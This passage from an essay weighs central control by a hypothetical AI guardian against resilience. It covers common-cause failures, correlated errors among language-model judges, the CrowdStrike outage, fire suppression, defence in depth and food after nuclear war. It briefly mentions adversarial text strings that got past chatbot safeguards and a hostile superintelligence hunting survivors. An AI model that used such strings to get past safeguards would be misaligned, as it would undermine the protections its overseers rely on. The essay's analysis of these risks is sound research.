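Connections between systems can have a similar effect. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, repeat a thought experiment about 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying them together makes each much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. The world grain trade works similarly, because a country with a bad harvest can buy from others until a shock hits too many exporters together. Arnscheidt and colleagues conclude that certainty and control are unattainable goals for the global system, and that anything built to manage its complexity becomes part of that complexity. Their article is a review with no new data, so this conclusion is better read as a warning than as a finding.

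### Failures with a shared cause

Engineers usually protect a critical system by adding backups. Suppose three controllers each fail 1% of the time, and disaster follows only if all three fail together. If they fail independently, this happens one time in a million.

Now suppose that 5% of each controller's failures have a cause that disables all three. The chance of a shared failure is 5% of 1%, or one in 2,000, which is 500 times higher. Adding seven more controllers of the same kind would leave it at one in 2,000. To get back to about one in a million, the designers would have to reduce the shared portion from 5% to about 0.01%.

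This is the beta factor model of common-cause failure. A handbook from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, describes it as useful when data are scarce. The model assumes that a shared cause always disables every controller. In practice, a shared cause may disable only two of the three, so the model can overstate the danger.

Shared causes of failure can be hard to find even in equipment that looks different. The NRC handbook mentions the Sequoyah nuclear plant, where some backup pumps ran on electric motors and others on turbines so that one problem would not stop them all. In 1998 pumps of both kinds failed because of their packing, the material that seals the shaft.

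A single fault has also been mistaken for a sign of nuclear attack. In November 1961 the headquarters of the American bomber force lost contact with its air defence command and its missile-warning radars at the same moment. The lines were supposed to be independent, so an attack seemed more likely than a coincidence, and commanders told bomber crews to prepare for take-off. The crew of a bomber already flying near the radar station in Greenland reported that nothing had happened there. The lines had failed together because they all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

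Software has the same problem. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of a program for an anti-missile system. They ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance, because the students had found the same parts of the task difficult.

### AI models that make the same mistakes

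An AI guardian would probably consist of many models checking one another, so its safety would depend on how often they are wrong together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Some of this overlap is unsurprising, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest. But the overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when they had different developers and designs.

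Panels of models are less reliable than they look because the models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how 1,000 pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one pair. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.

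A standard formula converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, the answer is about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/φ, or about 2.6. The average judge was wrong on about 32% of the pairs, so about 16% of its errors were ones that all the others made too. That is three times the shared portion in the example of the three controllers. However, people often disagreed about these sentences themselves, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings.

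Mathematics problems have clearer answers. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 of them to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. This was about 2.5 times the rate Chen predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. The estimate is rough because there were only 17 such problems, and a few mistakes in the answer key would change it noticeably.

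Measuring only how often pairs of models fail together can mislead, because it doesn't determine how often the whole group does. Suppose three models each get half of all questions wrong, and any two of them are both wrong on a quarter. All three could then be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or on none.

Taking a majority vote among models does not necessarily help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the majority vote did not always select it.

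Using models from different families may do little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 models whose weights anyone can download. With one method of reading a model's internal activity, mixing families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share also depends on how often each model is wrong, so a checker from a different family may be no improvement if it is less accurate.

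Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, a tester asks two models whether 61 is larger than 72 and, separately, whether it is smaller. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share at least one error, because the two answers contradict each other. The check misses a shared error if both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

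Most of the models in these studies are weaker than the best models of December 2026, which make fewer mistakes of this kind. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that different models may share more of the mistakes that remain. A guardian would also face people looking for shared weaknesses. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues designed strings of text that got past the safeguards of small open models, and the same strings often worked on commercial chatbots that the team had not used to design them.

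### The CrowdStrike outage

In July 2024 CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, caused the kind of disruption that customers had bought it to prevent. Falcon runs deep inside Windows, where it can detect and block attacks early. CrowdStrike regularly sends it new rules for recognising them.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these updates went wrong. A new type of rule could refer to 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Nobody noticed during testing because the test rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never tried to read it. On 19 July the company released a rule that required a particular value for that input. The software that checked the update was also written to expect 21 inputs, so it approved the rule. The program then tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

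CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had reached machines all over the world, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* found disruption at 759 American hospitals. Ten days after the update, about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online.

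Engineers, not AI, wrote the faulty rule that caused the outage. But an AI guardian, like the software that failed, would be one program running in many places, with deep access and fast updates. In the outage, deep access let a small mistake crash the whole machine. The updates were fast so that they could keep up with attackers.

CrowdStrike has since added the missing checks. It now releases such updates in stages and lets customers choose when to install them. If it had first sent the July update to 1% of the affected machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But the other 99% would have gone without the new protection during the wait.

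### Two mathematical trade-offs

Two formal results describe how protection against some shocks can increase the damage from others. The first comes from the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle, who introduced the term "highly optimised tolerance" in 1999. They showed that a system optimised for the shocks its designers expect can be very fragile to unexpected ones.

For example, suppose a forester manages two woods of 1,000 square kilometres each and can afford enough firebreaks to divide them into 22 plots in total. Any fire burns one whole plot, and fires have been 100 times as common in the west wood as in the east. To minimise the average loss, the forester should make 20 plots in the west and 2 in the east.

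| Layout | Average loss per fire, if fires follow the past pattern | Average loss per fire, if both woods become equally fire-prone |
|---|---|---|
| 11 plots in each wood | 91 km² | 91 km² |
| 20 plots in the west, 2 in the east | 54 km² | 275 km² |

The optimised layout cuts the average loss by 40%, but a fire in the east burns 500 square kilometres instead of 91. If the climate changes and fires become equally common in both woods, the optimised forest's average loss is three times that of the evenly divided one.

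The result assumes a designer with limited resources who minimises the average loss under a known pattern of shocks. A more cautious designer can avoid much of the fragility. In 2002 Mark Newman, Michelle Girvan and Doyne Farmer changed the model so that the designer gave more weight to very large losses, and the chance of a disastrous fire fell sharply.

The second result, which the engineer Hendrik Bode published in 1945, is about feedback. Let S(f) be the size of a disturbance at frequency f with a controller switched on, divided by its size with the controller off. Under certain conditions,

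∫ ln S(f) df = 0

over all frequencies. The logarithm is negative wherever the controller shrinks disturbances, so it has to be positive somewhere else, where the controller makes them larger. Noise-cancelling headphones that rely on feedback have this problem. If they halve the noise across a band 100 hertz wide, they have to double it across another 100 hertz or raise it by about 7% across 1,000 hertz. Designers try to put the increase where there is little noise to amplify.

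Bode's equation holds for a system that is linear (doubling the disturbance doubles the response), does not change over time and is stable without the controller. The system's response must also fade quickly enough at high frequencies, and the controller must have no advance warning of disturbances. If the system is unstable without the controller, the integral is positive, so the trade-off is worse.

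Societies meet few of these conditions. They change their own rules, respond to forecasts and can react far more strongly to one large shock than to ten small ones. Nobody has written an equation for how a country responds to disturbances at every frequency. Applying either result to civilisation is therefore an analogy, which gives a reason to look for shocks that a guardian would make worse but cannot prove that any exist.

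### Fires, floods and smallpox

More direct evidence comes from places where people have suppressed small disturbances for decades. In 1996 the ecologists C. S. Holling and Gary Meffe described a "pathology" of command and control in managing natural resources. They argued that when managers suppress natural variation to keep yields steady, the ecosystem loses resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb a disturbance without turning into a different kind of system.

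Fire suppression is one of the best-known cases. In 1935 the US Forest Service adopted a policy of putting out every fire by 10 a.m. the day after someone reported it. In the dry pine forests of the American West, frequent light fires had cleared brush and young trees. Without these light fires, fuel built up, and the fires that did occur became more likely to reach the treetops and kill whole stands.

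Suppression can also make the average fire more severe, even without a build-up of fuel, because crews put out mild fires and the ones that escape burn in the worst weather. Mark Kreider and colleagues found this effect in simulations in 2024. A higher average severity does not by itself mean more total damage, because putting out mild fires raises the average even if the severe fires are unchanged.

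The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. In 1999, Jon Keeley and colleagues examined fire records from California's shrublands and found that fires had not become larger since 1910, despite decades of suppression. More people had moved in and started more fires, and the researchers suggested that suppression had helped to offset the increase.

Levees can increase flood losses by changing where people live. The geographer Gilbert White warned in the 1940s that flood defences encouraged building on flood plains. In Bangladesh, Md Ruknul Ferdous and colleagues compared areas along the Jamuna River that had different levels of protection. Better-protected areas had denser populations and higher death rates in the 2017 flood. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of the levees from other differences between the areas.

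A levee that makes floods rarer but larger may still be worthwhile. Suppose a river floods a town every 10 years and does $10 million of damage each time, an average of $1 million a year. If a levee reduces this to one flood every 200 years, it lowers the average loss unless each flood now costs more than $200 million. A town can accept far fewer but somewhat larger floods because the rest of the country can help it rebuild. Nobody could help if all of civilisation collapsed, so a guardian that replaced many survivable disasters with one unsurvivable disaster would not be worth having, even if it lowered the average number of deaths.

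In other cases control has simply reduced losses. The North Sea flood of 1953 killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands. The Dutch then built much stronger defences, and no flood from the sea has killed anyone there since, although more people and property now depend on the barriers. Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century, and vaccination ended its natural spread in 1977. Most people alive now have no immunity, so a deliberate release would be more dangerous than it would have been in 1970, but this added risk is small compared with the benefit of eradicating the disease.

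Whether suppressing small disasters leads to larger ones depends largely on whether the small ones had a useful effect that is now missing. Light fires removed fuel, and regular floods discouraged people from building by the river. Smallpox outbreaks left survivors immune, but vaccines could provide immunity with far fewer deaths. Before a guardian suppressed one kind of small disaster, its designers would need to know whether those disasters had a useful effect and, if so, how to replace it.

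They would also need a plan for living without the guardian. Arnscheidt and colleagues use the term "latent risk" for danger that stays dormant until conditions change. Their example is spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. If the spraying suddenly stopped, the Earth would warm very quickly. A guardian that suppressed outbreaks or wars for generations could create a similar danger if it stopped working.

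### Could safety measures increase the final harm?

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a related argument about protection from AI. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but could not prevent the fall, so giving it to her would turn a few broken bones into a fatal accident.

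Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious AI safety failure, which they define as one directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, is certain to happen eventually.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make the world worse.

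This argument implies that people should not make AI safer, a conclusion Cappelen and colleagues consider highly implausible. They present it as a puzzle because the reasoning seems sound. They don't apply the argument to safety in general, since sterilising a scalpel, for example, does not lead to more dangerous scalpels. But AI safety measures can attract investment and so help developers build more powerful systems, and it seems reasonable to expect failures to get worse as AI improves.

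The premise that failure is certain is more doubtful, because an imperfect system may never fail if its hazard rate falls fast enough. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety depends on fallible people and devices, and that each step towards perfection is harder than the last. Even if AI's power to protect kept pace with its power to harm, a temporary lapse could cause disaster. These are good reasons to doubt that the risk will fall that fast, but they do not show that it can't.

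Another difficulty is that the argument compares only first failures. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. Someone who can save only the village should do so, even though the first attack will then be larger. They accept that such cases are complicated and point out that destroying the village might lead the town to protect itself. An early AI failure would likewise be useful only if it made later failures less likely or less harmful. People might learn from it, or they might fix one fault and carry on building.

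There may also be a limit to how bad a failure can get. If that limit is human extinction, and AI could already cause it, a safety measure that delayed the failure by a century would give people another hundred years without making the failure worse. Cappelen and colleagues answer that extinction may not be the worst possible outcome, since a powerful AI could instead enslave or torture people indefinitely.

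They also concede that the climber can use handles fixed to the rock both to get higher and to slow her fall, so the fall may do less harm even from a greater height. The argument may therefore not apply to measures that make a failure both less likely and less damaging. The climber could also come down. If developers can stop building more powerful AI, or build it much more slowly, nobody has to choose between a smaller failure and a larger one.

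Much of the same reasoning applies to protection by AI. If an AI guardian works well for a century, it will probably gain more authority and fewer people will be able to replace it, so a failure after a hundred years could be worse than one after ten. This is a reason to limit how much depends on the guardian and to test what happens without it, rather than to make it less reliable.

### Redundancy and slack

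Backups are useful even when they share some of their failures. In the system of 100 necessary parts, the chance of failure was 9.5% a year. If each part has a backup that fails independently, the chance falls to about 0.01%. If 5% of each part's failures also disable its backup, the chance is about 0.5%, much higher than with independent backups but still almost twenty times lower than with none.

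Slack gives people time to respond. After the 2011 tsunami, Toyota asked its suppliers to keep two to six months' worth of computer chips in stock. When chips ran short worldwide early in 2021, other carmakers had to close factories while Toyota largely kept going. But the shortage outlasted the stocks, and Toyota cut its planned production for that September by about 40%. Slack protects against a shock of limited length, and somebody has to pay for it even in years without a shock.

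Companies tend to buy too little spare capacity. Manheim points out that a firm can lose no more than its own business, even if its failure brings down many others, so it has little reason to pay for everyone else's safety. An authority could correct this by requiring spare capacity, as banking regulators did when they made banks hold more capital after the 2008 financial crisis. This is a good argument for some central control, but regulators can require backups without watching everyone or having the final say over everything.

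A guardian with total control could keep spare computers, several power supplies and many copies of itself, but all of them would serve the same authority, which Bostrom acknowledges would be a single point of failure. If that authority made a disastrous decision, the only useful backup would be an independent body able to overrule it, and total control rules out such a body.

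## Resilience, and when it protects better than control

Any system for preventing disasters may fail, so people also need ways to get through the disasters it misses. Resilience is the capacity to absorb a shock, adapt and recover, including from shocks nobody foresaw. Many critics of total control prefer resilience because it does not require an authority that can watch and stop everyone, but it offers almost no protection against a few hazards.

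### Two kinds of resilience

Holling, a critic of command and control in managing natural resources, distinguishes two meanings of resilience in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996). Engineering resilience is how well a system resists a disturbance and how quickly it returns to normal. Ecological resilience is the size of the disturbance a system can absorb before it turns into a different kind of system. A power grid that restores supply within an hour has engineering resilience. A town that loses its grid for a year but still feeds everyone, using generators, wood stoves and ration books, has ecological resilience, even though life there is far from normal.

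Improving the first kind can reduce the second. In the grasslands of east and south Africa, wild herds used to graze an area heavily and then leave it to recover. Heavy grazing favoured deep-rooted grasses that can survive drought, while the recovery periods favoured more productive grasses that cannot, so both persisted. Ranchers replaced this pattern with steady, moderate cattle grazing. The productive grasses took over and output rose, but the drought-resistant ones declined. A drought that the old grassland would have survived could then turn the land into woody scrub, perhaps permanently.

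Holling also looked for counterexamples and found one in warm-blooded animals, which flourish while keeping their body temperature almost constant. He found that cold-blooded land animals can survive a range of internal temperatures of about 40°C, cold-blooded water animals 30°C, and birds and mammals only 20°C. Tight control went with a narrower margin for error, but its benefits evidently outweighed this disadvantage. A mammal can also seek shade or grow thicker fur, so controlling one thing tightly is less dangerous if the rest of the system can still adapt.

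Advocates of resilience also have to say whether they want to preserve a government, people's lives or people's ability to choose their future. Resilience is not always good. A police state that survives every famine and revolt is highly resilient, and the locked-in regimes discussed earlier would be more so. Boin, Comfort and Demchak (2010) point out in *The Rise of Resilience* that no society can return exactly to its state before a disaster. They also note that scholars disagree about whether a resilient society must come out stronger or only function again, and about whether resilience includes adapting before the shock.

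### Wildavsky's choice between anticipation and resilience

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky brought the idea into debates about safety. A few days after the accident at Three Mile Island, Wildavsky (1979) defended his view, in *Trial Without Error*, that trying to eliminate risk is itself dangerous. He argued that if people need a guarantee against error before they try anything, they can't do anything new or learn from mistakes.

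Aaron Wildavsky developed the argument for resilience in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. In a passage quoted in the essay *Carrying the Fire*, he calls anticipation "a mode of control by a central mind", which tries to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage. Resilience means coping with unexpected dangers once they have appeared and "learning to bounce back". An AI guardian with total control would be an extreme form of anticipation.

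Wildavsky and Wildavsky's *Risk and Safety* argues that anticipation works only if people know what harm to expect, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience requires much less foresight, but it needs a large supply of resources with many uses, such as knowledge, wealth, energy and communications. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Short's (1990) review of the book, explains that Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people could predict a danger well and knew what to do about it. Otherwise, he wanted to rely more on resilience, because misguided prevention could do harm and waste resources.

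Applied to some of the hazards in this debate, his rule gives these results:

| | People know how to stop it | People do not know how to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **People can predict it** | An asteroid found decades ahead: deflect it | A supereruption that gives years of warning: mainly store food |
| **People cannot predict it** | A new natural virus: mainly keep hospitals and vaccine factories ready | A weapon nobody has thought of: build up general resources |

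Wildavsky's evidence was largely that richer societies are safer. He compared the Los Angeles earthquake of 1971, which killed about 65 people, with a slightly weaker one the next year in Managua, Nicaragua. He put the deaths in Managua in the tens of thousands, though most estimates range from about 4,000 to 11,000. The comparison supports his argument less than it seems to, because the Managua earthquake struck directly beneath the city centre, and because wealth pays for anticipation, such as Los Angeles's strict building codes, as well as resilience.

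Short makes a similar point about public health, where governments saved many lives by monitoring for dangers in advance. He also doubts that companies will learn from their errors if hiding them is more profitable. Katzman (1988), reviewing *Searching for Safety*, suggests a compromise of anticipating dangers from familiar technologies whose failures are not catastrophic, and relying on a general capacity to respond when technologies are unfamiliar.

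That compromise does not settle what to do about an unfamiliar technology whose first failure could be fatal. Trial and error works only if people survive the error and can learn from it. Wildavsky partly allowed for this in 1979, when he wrote that relying entirely on resilience would overload people's capacity to respond. He proposed guarding against the most likely or most dangerous threats and dealing with the rest as they arose.

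### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, offer a way to combine the two strategies. A hazard must get through three layers of defence to cause extinction. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops it from becoming a global catastrophe. Resilience, which they use in a narrower sense than Wildavsky, stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone or leaving survivors who eventually die out.

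Let c be the probability that a catastrophe starts, g the probability that it becomes global if it starts, and e the probability that it ends in extinction if it becomes global. The probability of extinction is then

p = c × g × e

Suppose there is a 20% chance that somebody releases an engineered virus this century and causes a serious outbreak, a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes a global catastrophe, and a 5% chance that such a catastrophe leads to extinction. These invented figures give a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction.

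| Change | Chance of global catastrophe | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Halve c, from 20% to 10% | 1% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Halve g, from 10% to 5% | 1% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Halve e, from 5% to 2.5% | 2% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Halve all three | 0.5% | 1 in 8,000 |

Halving any of the three probabilities has the same effect on the chance of extinction, but a cut of two percentage points matters more when the probability is smaller. It lowers the chance of extinction by a tenth if it comes from c, by a fifth if it comes from g and by two-fifths if it comes from e. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which probability people can halve the most times with the money available. The first improvements to a layer are usually the cheapest, so a large enough budget should normally cover all three layers.

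A large asteroid impact is one exception. The catastrophe would almost certainly be global, and little could be done after the impact to contain it. The money should go to deflecting asteroids and to surviving an impact.

The table also shows a drawback of investing only in the last layer. Halving e does not reduce the 2% chance of a global catastrophe, which could kill billions of people without ending the species. Better prevention and response would reduce the chances of both catastrophe and extinction. If two measures reduce the chance of extinction equally for the same price, the one that acts earlier is therefore better.

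The formula is exact, but nobody can measure the three probabilities well. Work on one layer can weaken another. Travel restrictions, for example, might slow an epidemic but delay research on a treatment. One disaster can also weaken the defences against the next. In 1977 a bomb closed an airport in the Canary Islands, and controllers diverted its flights to Tenerife. Parked aircraft blocked the taxiway there, so two jumbo jets had to taxi along the runway. They collided in fog, killing 583 people in the deadliest accident in aviation history.

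### One failure or one survivor

Central control often protects better than independent communities when one failure is enough to cause disaster, but independent communities are often safer if recovery needs only one of them to survive.

Suppose each of the world's 195 countries has its own guardian against a virus that would kill everyone if released anywhere. Each guardian fails 0.1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.999¹⁹⁵, or about 18%. A single worldwide guardian with the same failure rate would fail 0.1% of the time. For the 195 national guardians together to be as reliable, each could fail no more than about once in 195,000 times.

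Now suppose that humanity can recover if just one of 195 communities survives, and that each independently faces a 90% chance of destruction. The chance that all of them perish is 0.9¹⁹⁵, or about 1 in 840 million. If everyone belonged to one community facing the same danger, the chance would be 90%.

Real hazards differ in how they could reach everyone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues separate dangers that are everywhere at once, those that people carry with them, and those directed by someone trying to leave no survivors. Other catastrophes could cause extinction more slowly, by ruining the environment or destroying an ability that people need to survive. The sorting below uses these distinctions.

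| Hazard | Is one failure of prevention enough to start it? | Could humanity recover from one surviving community? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Yes, if the virus spreads easily | Probably, if the community is isolated and nobody attacks it |
| Nuclear war that darkens the sky | Yes, a war between two states could be enough | Probably, if the community can still produce food |
| Large asteroid or supereruption | Yes, though nobody can yet prevent a supereruption | Probably, on the same condition |
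| Severe solar storm | Nobody can prevent the storm itself | Yes |
| Hostile superintelligence | Yes, if the first one can defeat all opposition | No, because it could search for survivors |
| Deadly gamma-ray burst | Nobody can prevent the burst | No, unless people live far from the Earth |

The risk of an engineered pandemic is a reason for both control and resilience. One failure can be enough to release the virus, which favours strict control of the few places able to make it. If the virus does get out, the survival of one community can be enough for civilisation to continue, which favours having many communities that do not depend on each other. An authority with total control might be better at preventing a release but make an outbreak harder to survive, because every community would depend on it.

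Both calculations assume that failures are independent, and a common cause of failure would change the results in opposite directions. If all 195 guardians ran the same software and could only fail together, the chance of at least one failure would fall from 18% to 0.1%. If a single cause had a 1% chance of destroying all 195 communities, the chance that none survived would rise from 1 in 840 million to about 1 in 100. With a 1% shared risk, 44 communities would be enough to make the risk from independent failures smaller than the shared risk. Looking for the shared cause would then be better than founding more communities.

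Distance alone does not make communities independent. Two islands on opposite sides of the world share an atmosphere and may buy their medicines from the same factory. The surviving community also has to be large enough. Baum's *Resilience to Global Catastrophe* reports estimates of the smallest human population likely to last for many generations, ranging from 150 to 40,000 people. Even a population of that size might not rebuild civilisation. Baum cites a study he co-wrote that found no empirical support for some writers' assumption that humanity would recover fully from anything short of extinction.

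### Islands and refuges

Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, reviewed 152 documents on which places would cope best with nuclear war, eruptions, asteroid impacts, pandemics and the loss of infrastructure. They found no place resilient to all of these, but Australia ranked highest overall. It grows plenty of food across several climate zones and, by their account, its mainland has had no volcanic eruption for thousands of years. It is also far from most likely nuclear targets, though its alliance with the United States could make it a target. The ranking is only a rough guide, because it is based partly on how often the documents mentioned each country and partly on the reviewers' own inferences.

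During the Covid-19 pandemic, excess mortality was 64.8 deaths per 100,000 people on islands and 194.3 elsewhere, even though islands generally had weaker health systems. Places that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it, many of them islands, had 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 than expected in 2020 and 2021, while other places had 166.5 more. The effects of geography and policy are hard to separate in these figures, but longer border closures were associated with fewer deaths only on islands.

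An island that can shut out a virus may still depend on imports. In 2023 Nick Wilson and colleagues estimated that New Zealand exports enough food to feed its own population 3.9 times over. If a nuclear winter cut production by 61%, what remained of that food would still feed the population about one and a half times over. But the country closed its only oil refinery in 2022, and its tractors and lorries need fuel.

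Many qualities that help a society against one hazard weaken it against another. Jehn and colleagues note that an industrial country can make its own spare parts but has more to lose if the power fails. Solar and wind power reduce the need to import fuel, but both would produce less under a darkened sky. A strong central government can move supplies quickly, while local decision-making avoids dependence on a single point of failure. Overall, Jehn and colleagues favour democratic and decentralised societies, though much of the evidence consists of correlations and historical analogies.

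Governments could also build refuges where a small population would live permanently apart from everyone else. Keeping the air breathable in a completely sealed refuge is difficult. Biosphere 2, a closed habitat in Arizona, cost roughly $150 million to build and housed eight people for two years from 1991. Oxygen fell from about 21% of the air to about 14%, and the operators had to pump more in. A refuge from disease could filter outside air instead, which would be much easier.

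Extra refuges might not reduce the chance of extinction much. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite Nick Beckstead's argument that isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide much of the same protection. *Extinction of the human species* concludes that it is unclear whether a nuclear war or pandemic could plausibly kill everyone.

### Food without sunlight

Preparing to feed everyone after a nuclear war, asteroid impact or volcanic eruption could help many more people. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could reduce yields of major crops by 10 to 50%, according to a study that Baum cites. Existing food stocks would feed the world's population for only about four to seven months.

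The cheapest source of extra food is the grain that farmers now feed to animals. In normal times, redirecting crops from livestock to people could provide enough calories for another four billion people. It would feed fewer people after a catastrophe, because harvests would be smaller.

Governments could also store much more food. An adult who eats 2,100 kilocalories a day needs about 220 kg of grain a year. A year's supply for 8 billion people would be about 1.75 billion tonnes, which would cost roughly $440 billion at $250 a tonne, excluding storage. That is less than half the yearly cost of Bostrom's surveillance system at his illustrative price. But that much grain is more than half of the world's yearly cereal harvest, so buying it quickly would raise prices and leave poor people hungry. Governments could instead build up the stock over decades, or store enough for a few months and prepare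 to produce food in other ways.

Several of these methods need little or no sunlight. People could grow mushrooms on wood, convert paper mills to make sugar from plant fibre, or feed natural gas to bacteria that make protein. Seaweed needs some light but grows quickly and tolerates a darker sky. In 2024 Jehn and other colleagues simulated seaweed farming after a large nuclear war. They found that farms in tropical seas could supply the equivalent of 45% of the world's food demand within 9 to 14 months, counting food, animal feed and biofuel together.

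That would be too late if people had only existing stocks, which would run out at least two months earlier. Rationing, reduced harvests and former animal feed would have to fill the gap. The plan also requires ropes, boats and governments that still cooperate, so anyone relying on it would need to practise first. Nobody has yet produced food in these ways at close to the necessary scale.

When harvests fail, trade could determine who has enough to eat. After the Tambora eruption of 1815 ruined harvests, grain from Russia helped prevent famine in parts of Europe, according to Jehn and colleagues. They warn that export bans could be especially harmful now, because one country's ban can lead others to hoard too.

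### Seeds, power and the means to rebuild

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Arctic Norway holds duplicates of seeds from collections around the world, so that if one copy is lost, another may survive. It was cheap to build, at about 45 million kroner, or roughly $9 million in 2008. Researchers first withdrew seeds in 2015, after the war in Syria cut them off from their collection near Aleppo. They grew new plants from the duplicates and sent fresh seeds back to the vault. After a worldwide collapse, however, many countries might have no way to reach Svalbard.

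Power grids are harder to duplicate. If operators switch off a grid to protect it from a solar storm, then to restart it they need power stations that can start without outside electricity, and a way to talk to each other. Telephone and internet services may have failed for lack of power, so Jehn and colleagues suggest keeping shortwave radios. For a similar reason, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against storing the plans for a power cut only on computers.

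Older equipment can make a power grid easier to restore after an attack. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Staff drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, restoring supply within hours. A more automated grid might have been more efficient in normal operation but harder to recover. If an AI ran the grid, people would still need manual switches and regular practice in using them. Both would also help after an attack by someone misusing AI.

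### Does resilience suit unknown threats better?

Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, argues that risk management suits unknown threats about as well as resilience does. By risk management he means reducing both the probability of harm and its size. Stored food is useful after an eruption, a war or a disaster nobody imagined, which is a natural reason to prefer resilience when the threat is unknown. But if people knew nothing about a threat, they could not prepare for it under either approach, and in practice they nearly always know something.

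His example is Venice during the plague. The Venetians knew nothing about bacteria, but they could see that a disease was spreading and quarantined incoming ships. Quarantine reduced the chance of infection, which counts as risk management, and helped the city keep functioning, which counts as resilience.

Baum is right that the two approaches overlap. A risk analyst can estimate, at least roughly, how many deaths a food stock would prevent. But the approaches differ in how much they depend on such estimates. If analysts misjudge which of five disasters will cause a famine, a food stock still helps, but a telescope built to find asteroids is no help if the cause is a volcano. So resilience has an advantage for disasters that have different causes but similar effects.

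Resilience has no such advantage against an enemy vastly more powerful than humanity. Baum gives the examples of superintelligent AI and hostile extraterrestrials, and concludes that people could do little to become resilient to either. This limit is very important if Ord's estimates are right, because AI accounts for well over half of his total for existential risk. Refuges and seaweed would help very little against AI. People would have to prevent the catastrophe or stop it while the AI was still weak enough to defeat.

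A permanent worldwide tyranny could also leave everyone alive but unable to recover. In that case, the most useful survivor would be a free country strong enough to stay independent, rather than people in a bunker.

### Who bears the shock

Critics on the political left argue that governments use talk of resilience to shift burdens onto the people who suffer disasters. In 2013 the political theorist Jonathan Joseph argued that the idea of resilience fits a style of government that makes individuals responsible for coping with risks they did not create. After Hurricane Katrina and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the New Orleans lawyer Tracie Washington said, "Stop calling me resilient". She thought officials who praised people for enduring one disaster would feel free to expose them to another.

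Hurricane Katrina illustrates the problem. Boin and colleagues note that the disaster had been predicted and that the levees, pumping stations and canals meant to protect New Orleans failed. The people affected needed better levees as well as help to recover. Short raises a related objection to Wildavsky, who adds up benefits and harms across society. The people who gain from trial and error are often not the ones who suffer from the errors, and a promise that society will be safer on average is unlikely to satisfy someone living beside a chemical plant.

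These are strong objections to cutting prevention and telling people to cope, but they don't show that food stocks or backup power are ineffective. A government can reduce the unfairness by paying for them out of general taxation. Critics can also check whether spending on prevention falls when officials start to talk about resilience.

Preparing for disaster could make leaders less careful to avoid it. During the Cold War, critics of civil defence feared that a state with good shelters might try to fight and win a nuclear war. Baum thinks this effect is probably small for global catastrophes, because nearly everyone wants to avoid them, but acknowledges that nobody has studied it rigorously.

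Prevention can create false confidence too. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) warns that a simple technical fix for one hazard may give politicians an excuse to ignore the weaknesses that would make other hazards deadly. For example, a government that paid for an AI guardian might decide it no longer needed grain stores.

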